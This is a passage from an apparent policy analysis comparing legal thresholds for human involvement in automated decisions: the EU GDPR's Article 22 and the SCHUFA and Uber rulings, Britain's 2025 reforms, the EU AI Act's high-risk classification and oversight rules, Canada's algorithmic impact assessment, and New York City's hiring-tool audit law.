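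Suppose one lender refuses 96 of every 100 applicants with a low score and another refuses 60. The same score is probably a decision when it goes to the first lender, but may not be one when it goes to the second. The agency that calculates the score therefore has to classify its own act by how its customers will use the result. It could forbid customers by contract to rely strongly on the score, but this would change little unless somebody checked the lenders' files.

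The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of how much a lender relies on the score. People with low scores often have low incomes, so a lender that never looked at the score might still refuse most of them. A better test would compare applicants who have different scores but are alike in everything else the lender considers. Only the lender has the records for that comparison, so the agency and the applicant would have to argue without that evidence.

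The ruling concerned credit agencies, but the reasoning could extend to a company that ranks job applicants for employers or scores tenants for landlords. It could also apply to the welfare agency if a contractor runs its fraud model. The clerk confirmed all 1,000 flags, which suggests that the agency draws very strongly on them. The flag could then be the decision, and moving her click forward by a day would make no difference. The argument is weaker if the agency runs the model itself, because one organisation then holds all the information, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise. A regulator would then have to rely on the older argument that her review is only a token one.

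### Uber and Ola: employees who could not be shown to have decided

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal tested a company's claims about human review on 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling. Drivers from Britain and Portugal had brought cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, whose European operations were based in Amsterdam. Some had lost their Uber accounts, and therefore their work, after the company's software detected signs of fraud.

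Uber replied that people had made those decisions. It said that specialists on its risk team investigated what the software found, and that two of them had to agree before the company deactivated a driver. The lower court accepted this in 2021. But the Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, or that any of them had talked to the drivers before deactivating them. The court therefore considered the human contribution little more than a symbolic act and treated the contested fraud deactivations as solely automated.

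The result depended heavily on who had the burden of proof. A driver cannot know whether two employees in another country studied his file or just clicked through it, so a court that accepts the company's description of its process will usually find human involvement. The Court of Appeal put the burden on the company, which has the records. It did not hold that the employees had done nothing, and the company might have won with the same employees and better documentation. An organisation could therefore respond to the ruling by improving either its reviews or its paperwork.

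The Court of Appeal also took a broad view of effects. Unlike the lower court, it found that Uber's system for matching drivers with passengers affected drivers significantly, and it also counted automated pricing and ratings as decisions under Article 22. In the Ola case it reached the same view of the company's fraud probability scores and earnings profiles for drivers. Outputs that are trivial on their own can add up to a significant effect. If software offers one driver rides worth £2 less than another's, 15 times a day, the difference over 250 working days is £7,500, which a test that looks at one ride at a time would miss.

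The EU's later directive on platform work, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, is harder for companies to avoid. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) points out in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that it provides for human review of decisions "taken or supported" by automated systems. "Supported" is a much lower threshold than "solely", so a company cannot avoid the review by adding a person to the process. The directive also clearly requires a human being to make the most serious decisions, which are those to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. There could still be a dispute like Uber's about whether the human who signed had really decided.

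### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, but has since replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law on 19 June 2025, made this change, and the new articles came into force on 5 February 2026. Under them, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

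This writes the regulators' objection to token review into the statute. An organisation can no longer argue that "solely" should be read literally. But "meaningful" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and the Act does not specify how long a reviewer must take or what she must read.

Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State may make regulations specifying which kinds of cases do or do not involve meaningful human involvement, and which decisions do or do not have a "similarly significant" effect. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but cannot amend them. The power could produce useful rules, for example that a reviewer who cannot see the applicant's file is never meaningfully involved. But a minister could also declare that a quick check of a list of benefit claims is enough. The government runs many of the systems these regulations would cover, so ministers would be setting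 rules for their own departments.

For now, organisations rely mainly on advice from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In 2025 the ICO committed to writing new guidance on automated decisions under the Act. Its existing guidance on AI, written under the old law, requires reviewers to play an active part, to have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and to weigh that recommendation against other factors. Under the ICO's general guidance, a decision is solely automated if a factory's system monitors a worker's productivity and sets their pay automatically. The guidance contrasts this with a clocking-in system that reports an employee's frequent lateness to a personnel manager, who reviews the record before issuing a warning. These examples are clear because the manager undoubtedly looked at the record.

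The Act also changed what follows when human involvement fails the test. Under the old Article 22, a solely automated decision with significant effects was unlawful unless one of the three grounds applied. Now an organisation may generally make one if it informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Restrictions like the old ones apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. A British lender therefore has less reason to use the loophole of staging a human review, because it can generally automate the decision lawfully if it provides those safeguards.

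The new wording does not settle the SCHUFA problem. The duty to consider profiling may help an applicant argue that a lender who follows a score closely was not meaningfully involved. That would make the lender's decision automated, but it would not make the agency's score a decision. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but need not follow it, because it came after Brexit.

### The Commission's rewrite and the Council's refusal

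On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 for the EU as well, as part of the Digital Omnibus, its package to simplify EU rules on data, privacy and cyber incidents. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording. A decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only if one of the existing three grounds applies. The contract ground would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

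European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, criticised both changes. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* describes the first as a shift from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions. Logically, "no, unless A, B or C" and "yes, but only if A, B or C" allow the same decisions. The wording still matters in doubtful cases, because courts usually read exceptions to a right narrowly, and the new text would no longer state a right.

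The second change would have had a larger effect. Under the regulators' guidelines, automation is unnecessary for a contract if the organisation has an effective and less intrusive way to decide. The regulators accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to produce a shortlist. A lender with 40 applications a day would struggle to justify automation this way, because two employees could read them. Under the Commission's wording, the lender could claim that automation was necessary even if those employees were available. EDRi predicted that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services.

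Germany raised a related concern in the Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a collection of member states' comments, where it entered a reservation on the phrase "regardless of whether". It feared that organisations would take the phrase to mean they need not consider a human decision as the less intrusive option. The Commission's explanatory text did little to prevent this reading, because its instruction to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions did not mention comparing them with a human decision.

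The draft also appears to have contained a mistake. It replaced paragraphs 1 and 2 of Article 22 with a single paragraph 1 but kept paragraph 3, which grants human intervention in cases "referred to in points (a) and (c) of paragraph 2", even though paragraph 2 would no longer exist. A court would presumably have read the reference as pointing to the list in the new paragraph 1.

| | Article 22 now | Commission's proposal, 2025 | Britain since February 2026 |
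| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Prohibited unless one of three grounds applies | Permitted only on one of three grounds | Generally permitted with safeguards, but restricted for sensitive data |
| What takes a decision outside the rule | Human involvement that is more than a token, according to regulators | The same | "Meaningful human involvement", in the statute |
| If a person could have decided instead | Counts against relying on a contract | Does not count against it | Generally irrelevant |
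| Who can settle disputed terms | Courts | Courts | Courts, or a minister by regulations |

Neither the Commission's proposal nor the current text changes or defines "solely", so the rewrite would have loosened the conditions for automated decisions without closing the old loophole.

The Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, dropped the rewrite of Article 22 early. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, the Council's compromise text of 20 February 2026 deleted the amendment and the accompanying explanation, so the article would stay as it is. The same draft removed the Commission's new definition of personal data, under which data would fall outside the GDPR for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person concerned. That definition could have narrowed Article 22 indirectly, because the article protects people only where the GDPR applies.

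The negotiations took another eight months. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, records that the Council's presidency had produced five compromise texts and was proposing changes to fourteen articles of the GDPR. The governments agreed on their position on 21 October, and the Council announced it the same day in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* does not list Article 22 among the GDPR changes, which suggests that the February deletion survived.

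The Council and the European Parliament still have to agree on a single text. The day after the governments' agreement, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions could begin only once Parliament had reached its own position. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, draws on more than 1,000 amendments that members of Parliament have proposed to the parts on the GDPR and electronic privacy. In March EU leaders had asked for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of 2026. Until the two institutions agree, Article 22 applies in its 2018 wording, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in SCHUFA.

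## The EU AI Act and Canada's directive: domain lists and impact scores

If a loan officer properly reviews each refusal, a lender's decisions fall outside Article 22, but the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act still covers its credit-scoring software. The Act, in force since August 2024, classifies software by the purpose intended by its provider, the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. If that purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, the software is normally "high-risk", and the provider must test it, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. Canada's federal departments instead fill in a questionnaire about each system, and the score determines what they have to do.

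### Eight fields and the uses within them

Annex III of the Act covers eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. Each field has its own list of uses, and the annex does not cover software in the field that has none of them. In the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, the employment entry covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular" those that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. (A separate rule covers the safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices.)

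Some entries have exceptions. The entry on credit covers software that assesses whether a person is creditworthy, but not software for detecting financial fraud. A bank whose model does both from the same data has a reason to call it a fraud detector. That label would not exempt the model if the bank also used it to refuse loans, but a regulator would first have to discover that use. The welfare agency with 1,000 flagged claims could not easily use this exception, because it appears only in the entry on credit. A different entry covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits.

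The European Commission can add uses to the list without new legislation, but only within the eight fields, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*. A new use must also pose at least as much risk as those already listed. Housing, which American bills usually list, has no heading of its own in Annex III. The Commission could perhaps treat rented homes as an essential private service and so add software that screens tenants. It probably could not fit software that bans people from a social network under any heading, even if they earn their living there, so the EU would have to amend the Act to cover it.

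### Four grounds for exemption

Software with a listed use can still escape the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the classification rule, exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This places an influence threshold inside the scope test. A provider can claim the exemption if it intends the system to do any one of the following:

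- (a) perform a narrow procedural task;
- (b) improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- (c) detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the output;
- (d) prepare for an assessment that a listed use involves.

A system needs to meet only one ground to be exempt, so each added ground widens the exemption, unlike in the treaty on mercenaries, where all the conditions must be met. The Commission can add grounds if it has concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems are harmless. It must delete a ground if similar evidence shows that doing so is necessary to protect people.

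However, a provider cannot rely on any of these grounds if its system profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes predicting how well someone will perform at work.

### A tool that sorts job applications

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for one post and buys a tool to sort them. The provider would have classified the tool in roughly this order:

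1. It checks whether the tool is an AI system at all. Software that only follows rules written by people, such as rejecting anyone without a driving licence, generally falls outside the Act.
2. It looks for the use in Annex III and finds the filtering of job applications there.
3. It considers whether one of the four grounds applies.
4. It checks whether the tool profiles applicants, which would rule out the exemption.
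5. If the exemption survives, the provider documents its reasoning and registers the tool in an EU database. Otherwise it has to meet all the duties for high-risk systems.

The result depends on what the tool does with the applications.

| What the tool does | Ground the provider might claim | Does it profile anyone? | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Converts CVs to one format and files them by vacancy | (a) | No | Exempt |
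| Corrects the grammar of recruiters' finished assessments | (b) | No | Exempt |
| Flags shortlists that depart from a recruiter's usual pattern | (c) | Arguably, the recruiter | Open to dispute |
| Copies qualifications and years of experience into a table | (d) | Probably not | Probably exempt |
| Scores applicants and puts the best first | (d) | Yes | High-risk |

If a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, the scoring tool has in effect rejected the other 1,950, though its provider could argue that the tool does only preparatory work because the recruiter chooses whom to interview. The profiling rule denies the tool the exemption regardless of how much it influences the decision. In one of its examples, the European Commission reaches the same result by considering influence. A job-matching system cannot use the exemption because its recommendations directly affect which candidates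 employers see. *Employment Spotlight*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, also classes tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk, and notes that the employment entry protects freelancers and platform workers as well as employees.

A provider could move a system between the last two rows of the table with a minor update. Copying "six years as a nurse" from a CV into a column is probably not profiling, but rating those six years as "experience: strong" evaluates the applicant.

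### Who decides that a system is exempt

Under the EU AI Act, the provider decides whether its system is high-risk, as employers decide whether New York City's hiring law covers their tools. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted providers to notify a regulator, which would have had three months to object, but the final Act doesn't require this. A regulator can investigate afterwards and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the Act's high-risk duties, but by then employers may have used the system on thousands of applicants.

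The test also depends on the provider's intended purpose, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Geneva definition of autonomous weapons avoided this weakness by covering whatever a weapon can do. Under the Act, a provider could sell a general document sorter and state that it is not for recruitment, and employers could then find that it ranks CVs well. An employer who used it that way would take on the provider's duties, because the Act transfers them to anyone who turns a system to a high-risk purpose. This closes the gap in law, but a small company that bought office software may not know that it now has to carry out a provider's tests.

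A provider might also split one high-risk system into harmless-looking components: one that reads CVs, one that scores them and one that sorts the scores. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's draft guidelines exempt a component only if it is genuinely separable, performs strictly procedural or preparatory functions, and contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose. The component that reads CVs might qualify if the provider sold it separately, but the one that scores them would not.

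### What Article 14 requires of an overseer

Once a system is high-risk, Article 14 supplies the control standard. It requires the provider to build or specify oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, these must enable the people who oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
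- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 14, a recruiter who sees the scoring tool's 71 beside a name must be able to find out roughly what the number means and move the applicant up or down, but she does not have to look at any particular application. A provider might try to satisfy the provision on automation bias with just an on-screen warning. A separate article requires employers and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum review time for each case.

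Article 14 doesn't generally reserve decisions for people either. An employer could let the tool reject applicants automatically while an employee monitored it and kept the power to intervene. In Baum and Laux's terms, a switch is enough to comply with the Act. An applicant who wanted a human decision would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, an older law that gives her a stronger claim to one.

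The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Checking that a traveller matches her own passport photograph is not included. By far the most specific rule in the article is a gate that bars anyone from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

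How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches and each reviewer wrongly accepts 100 of them. If their errors are independent, both will accept only about 10. But if 50 of the 1,000 are close lookalikes that would fool anyone, and each reviewer's other 50 errors are careless ones scattered at random among the rest, about 53 will get through, because the second reviewer catches most of the first's careless errors but none of the lookalikes.

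The EU and its member states can also waive the two-person check by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Governments are most likely to use the technology in these fields, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. The waiver isn't limited to emergencies, such as when officers pursuing a suspect through a station may not have time to find a second reviewer.

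### How many systems can companies classify?

In March 2023, before the EU had settled the Act's text, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems that companies use in functions such as recruitment, purchasing and customer service. Its study, *AI Act* (2023), classed 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk, but could not clearly classify the other 40 per cent, so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. The unclear cases included systems in employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

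The study cannot show how clear the present Act is, because it used three competing drafts and did not apply the exemption in Article 6(3). Its sample also came mainly from industry and was skewed towards Germany. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* also attributes the unclear results partly to a lack of information about some systems. A provider knows more about its own product than a researcher reading a short description, so some of the 40 per cent may be due more to a lack of detail in the descriptions than to bad drafting.

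A later study, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, examined 628 German AI start-ups and could not conclusively classify 69 of them, or 11 per cent. About a quarter of the remaining 559 were high-risk, more than people commonly assumed. The high-risk share of all 628 would be 23 per cent if none of the unclear start-ups were high-risk and 34 per cent if all were. This range is much narrower than the one from 2023, but clearer law may not be the reason, because the samples differ and a start-up with a single product is easier to classify than a large company's purchasing software.

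The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission published only a draft, in May, and invited comments until 23 June, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover the exemption in about seven pages, including separate parts on profiling and preventing circumvention. Examples help most when a product closely resembles one of them, so a provider with an unusual product still has to interpret phrases such as "narrow procedural task".

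### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a companion to the package that would have rewritten Article 22, became law much faster. Digital Policy Alert records that Parliament passed it on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement includes Article 14, so its control standard doesn't yet bind anyone.

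The delay matters more because systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus explains that one unit on the market is enough to qualify, so a provider that lawfully sells a single copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private employers have no such deadline. Most software changes often, which limits the value of the exemption, though a provider might put off a useful redesign to keep it.

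In November 2025 the Commission proposed ending providers' duty to register systems they consider exempt under Article 6(3). In the final law, Parliament and the Council kept the duty but shortened the entry. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the original form, which required a short summary of why the system was not high-risk and a list of the member states where it was available. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* marks both points as deleted. Providers must still name themselves and the system, describe the system's purpose and identify the ground they rely on for the exemption.

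A journalist who looks up a hiring tool will therefore learn that its provider claims ground (d), but not why, or whether anyone in her country can buy the tool. The provider must still write down its full assessment before putting the system on the market and give it to a national authority on request. But a list of grounds without reasons gives the authority little help in choosing which assessments to request.

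The Omnibus also softened the general duty to train staff. Companies that supply or use AI previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but under the new article they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The separate duty to appoint competent overseers for high-risk systems remains, though it too takes effect only when the high-risk rules apply.

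### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages Canada's federal administration, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive binds federal departments but not companies or provinces. It defines its scope by effects, covering decisions that affect a client's legal rights, privileges or interests. A system needs very little influence over such a decision to be covered. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes any system that makes or supports the decision at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision, so adding a clerk would not take the welfare agency's fraud model outside the directive.

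The department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts a system into service. The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk questions cover topics such as how hard the algorithm is to explain, whether the clients are vulnerable, and whether officials could reverse the effects of a decision. Each answer is worth points, and the total as a share of the maximum determines which of four impact levels the system receives.

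| Level | Share of maximum score | Expected impact | Who may decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A person must make the final decision |

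The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedures for fair treatment. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for mitigation, it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score:

final score = 0.85 × risk score.

A mitigation score below 80 per cent does not reduce the risk score. Suppose a department wants to rank applicants for government jobs, and its risk score is 55 per cent of the maximum. That puts the system at Level III, where a person must make each final decision. If the department also scores 82 per cent on mitigation, its final score falls to about 47 per cent, which puts the system at Level II and allows it to reject applicants by itself. Any risk score from 51 to about 58 per cent can drop a level in this way. Better safeguards do reduce risk, but they may not include the human decision that a rejected applicant would have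 had at Level III.

Canada's immigration department rated its model for sorting visitor visa applications from abroad at Level II. The model can approve the eligibility of the most routine applications, but officers decide the others and only an officer can refuse one. The department therefore keeps more human authority than the model's rating requires. Applicants may still wait longer if the model sends them to the slower queue.

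### Coverage and compliance in Canada

Despite the directive's broad wording, departments do not assess every automated tool. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, published a register of about 300 uses of automation in Canadian government. Departments had published fewer than 20 assessments by then. The gap overstates the number of violations, because many of the tools in the register, such as chatbots and internal analysis software, make no decision about a client. An earlier version of the directive, published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, also excluded national security systems and anything departments had developed or bought before April 2020, so an old system could keep making important decisions without a score.

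The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has recognised some of these problems in its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which lists scope and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. Publication lets outsiders compare a department's answers with what they know of the system. Systems at Level II or above must also undergo peer review, according to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, but the department chooses and commissions the reviewers.

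### Choosing between a list and a score

A list is easier to check from outside. Anyone who sees an advertisement for software that ranks job applicants can find that use in Annex III without access to the code. The list also treats competitors alike, since companies that sell the same ranking tool fall under the same entry. But it protects nobody in a field its drafters left out, and the exemption brings back some of the uncertainty the list was supposed to remove.

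Canada's approach handles new uses better because the directive covers any federal decision that affects a client's rights or interests. Officials can also revise the questionnaire without going to parliament, whereas the EU needed a new regulation to change a few lines of its registration form. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire had 85 questions, 51 on risk and 34 on mitigation, and officials have since added 21 more.

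The department that wants the system also fills in the form, and small, honest differences in judgement can change the result. Suppose the maximum score is 200 and a cautious official gives the job-ranking system 110 points, or 55 per cent. A more optimistic colleague chooses the next milder answer to ten questions, each worth one point less, perhaps calling an effect "moderate" instead of "high". The score falls to 50 per cent, and the directive no longer requires a human decision.

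Adding up points can also hide a grave harm. If questions about the effect on people account for 40 per cent of the points, a simple, well-understood program that makes irreversible decisions could score all of those points and no others. It would be at Level II and could decide alone, although irreversible effects are supposed to be typical of Level IV. A rule that put every irreversible decision at Level III or above, regardless of the other answers, would prevent this. The EU already treats profiling this way, since a provider cannot offset it with good answers to other questions.

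## New York City's hiring law: employers decide whether they are covered

New York City's hiring law covers an employer's software only if the software has enough influence over the decision. An employer that decides its software isn't covered doesn't have to file anything. By contrast, a Canadian department has to fill in a questionnaire to learn whether a person must make the final decision, and a European provider that claims an exemption will have to register it. Researchers have tried to count how many employers comply with the New York law, so there is more evidence about its influence threshold than about most others.

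### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening applicants or candidates for promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

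The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If software advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7. Under the "four-fifths rule", a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. The city sets no minimum ratio, and Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to drop a tool with a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

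The law does not reserve hiring decisions for people. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but under the city's rules the employer need not offer one. A tool's influence on the decision determines whether the employer has any duties. The statute covers a tool only if it produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, that the employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". It explicitly excludes calculators and spreadsheets, among other things, which addresses a common industry objection to low thresholds.

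The law covers screening at any stage, including the first review of applications. It doesn't cover software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

### How the city defined "substantially assist"

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the rules that implement it. Under the final rule, issued in April 2023, a tool substantially assists or replaces a decision in only three situations:

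1. The employer relies solely on the tool's output and considers nothing else.
2. The employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

Most of the narrowing came in the first draft, DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), which already contained the first two situations. The law firm Proskauer noted at the time that the draft narrowed some of the statute's broader language. In December, DCWP's second *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* cut two words from the third situation. The department said it had changed the definition "to ensure it is focused".

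| Version | Influence that counts | Techniques that count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute, 2021 | "Substantially assist or replace" a discretionary decision | Machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, with no further definition |
| First draft, September 2022 | Sole factor, heaviest factor, or used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions | A computer helps choose the inputs and their importance, and developers refine the model by cross-validation or with training and testing data |
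| Second draft, December 2022 | The same, without "or modify" | The same |
| Final rule, April 2023 | The same as the second draft | The refinement step is no longer necessary |

Removing "or modify" affects cases in which the software changes a person's judgement without reversing it. Suppose a recruiter ranks an applicant third, and a low score from the software moves her down to ninth. The score has modified the recruiter's conclusion, but an employer could argue that it has not overruled it. However, the department broadened the range of techniques covered, so the final rule applies to more kinds of software than either draft.

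Employers and software companies had pressed for a narrow definition of a covered tool. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites Groves and others, whose analysis of the public comments found that industry lobbying shaped the definition. The statute's phrase "substantially assist" resembles the "substantial factor" test in other American bills, but the rule brings it closer to a "controlling factor" test.

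### A score with 30 per cent of the weight

The weights in an employer's formula determine whether the second situation applies, but they may not show how much the software affects the ranking. Suppose an employer ranks 40 finalists by combining a software score, weighted at 30 per cent, with an interview rating, weighted at 70 per cent. The software score is not the heaviest criterion, so the second situation doesn't apply. But if the interviewers rate everyone between 7 and 8 out of 10 while the software's scores run from 0 to 10, the interview can separate two finalists by at most 0.7 points and the software by as much as 3, so the software largely determines the ranking. Conversely, if an employer uses ten criteria and gives the software 11 per cent and each of the others slightly less than 10, the law applies even though the other criteria carry 89 per cent of the weight.

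The employer also decides what counts as one criterion. If the tool's score carries 40 per cent of the weight and three interviewers' ratings carry 20 per cent each, the score is the heaviest criterion. If the employer merges the ratings into one "interview" criterion worth 60 per cent, the tool falls outside the second situation, even though every finalist gets the same total as before.

Employers have more difficulty staying below the threshold when software does the first screening. If the software had picked the 40 finalists from 2,000 applications and nobody had read the rest, the employer would have relied solely on the software's output. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, advises that companies are outside the law as long as human managers play the "predominant role". That test would exempt more employers than the rule does, because the rule would cover the employer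 with ten criteria even though its managers supplied most of the judgement.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers emailed to applicants, which the rules allow. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates.

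Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. That looks like a compliance rate of 5 per cent, but the rate should count only employers that use a covered tool, and outsiders don't know how many do. If *x* of the other 253 used a covered tool without posting an audit, the rate is

14 / (14 + *x*).

It is 100 per cent if *x* is 0, about 22 per cent if *x* is 50, and 5 per cent if *x* is 253. This range assumes that the law covered all 14 employers, but some may have published an audit just to be safe. One employer in the study posted an audit but stated in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

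Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance", a term that describes what the public can know and does not mean that an employer has broken the law. If the public cannot find an employer's audit, the employer may have no automated hiring tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have concluded that the law does not cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have chosen not to publish a finished audit. It may also have posted the audit where job seekers are unlikely to find it, or have notified applicants privately.

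Gerchick and colleagues found more audits in a longer search, which took hundreds of hours over 18 months. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, some of them from software vendors. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant tracking software. The gap does not measure violations, because the law does not cover software that only stores applications and schedules interviews.

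### What employers said about themselves

Consumer Reports emailed employers on behalf of the Cornell study. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This is the most direct evidence of how employers classify themselves, but the sample is small, and "does not apply" could mean either that an employer had no tool or that its tool fell below the threshold set by the definition of influence.

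Another employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that other employers had also backed away from the tools, even without enforcement. An employer that stops using the tools complies with the law, but its website looks the same as that of an employer that ignores the law.

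Some employers had probably misread the threshold. The students found statements telling applicants that a company did not rely solely on automated tools. That might help a company under Article 22 of the GDPR, if its human review was more than a token, but in New York it rules out only the first of the three situations. The law still covers a tool if its score is one of several criteria and gets more weight than any other.

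### The risk of publishing a bad result

Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit providers said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. The Cornell researchers also learned of an employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though they could not establish why.

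The clients that withheld their audits had tools within the law's scope, so the definition of influence does not explain why they withheld them. A published low impact ratio can help an applicant who sues for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year and note that a lawsuit can cost far more. A lawyer might therefore advise a client to withhold the audit and risk the fine.

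This risk now comes less from federal enforcement and more from state law. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about disparate impact, meaning unequal results that an employer may not have intended. That December, New York State expressly added disparate impact claims to its human rights law, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. State courts had already largely accepted these claims, so a bad audit remains a legal risk for an employer in the city.

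Legal risk can also affect how employers classify themselves. An employer that expects a low ratio has a reason to cut the tool's weight from 40 per cent to 30, or to decide that the tool was never the heaviest criterion. It could then lawfully choose not to publish if its account of the weights were true, but few outsiders could check that account.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's reply

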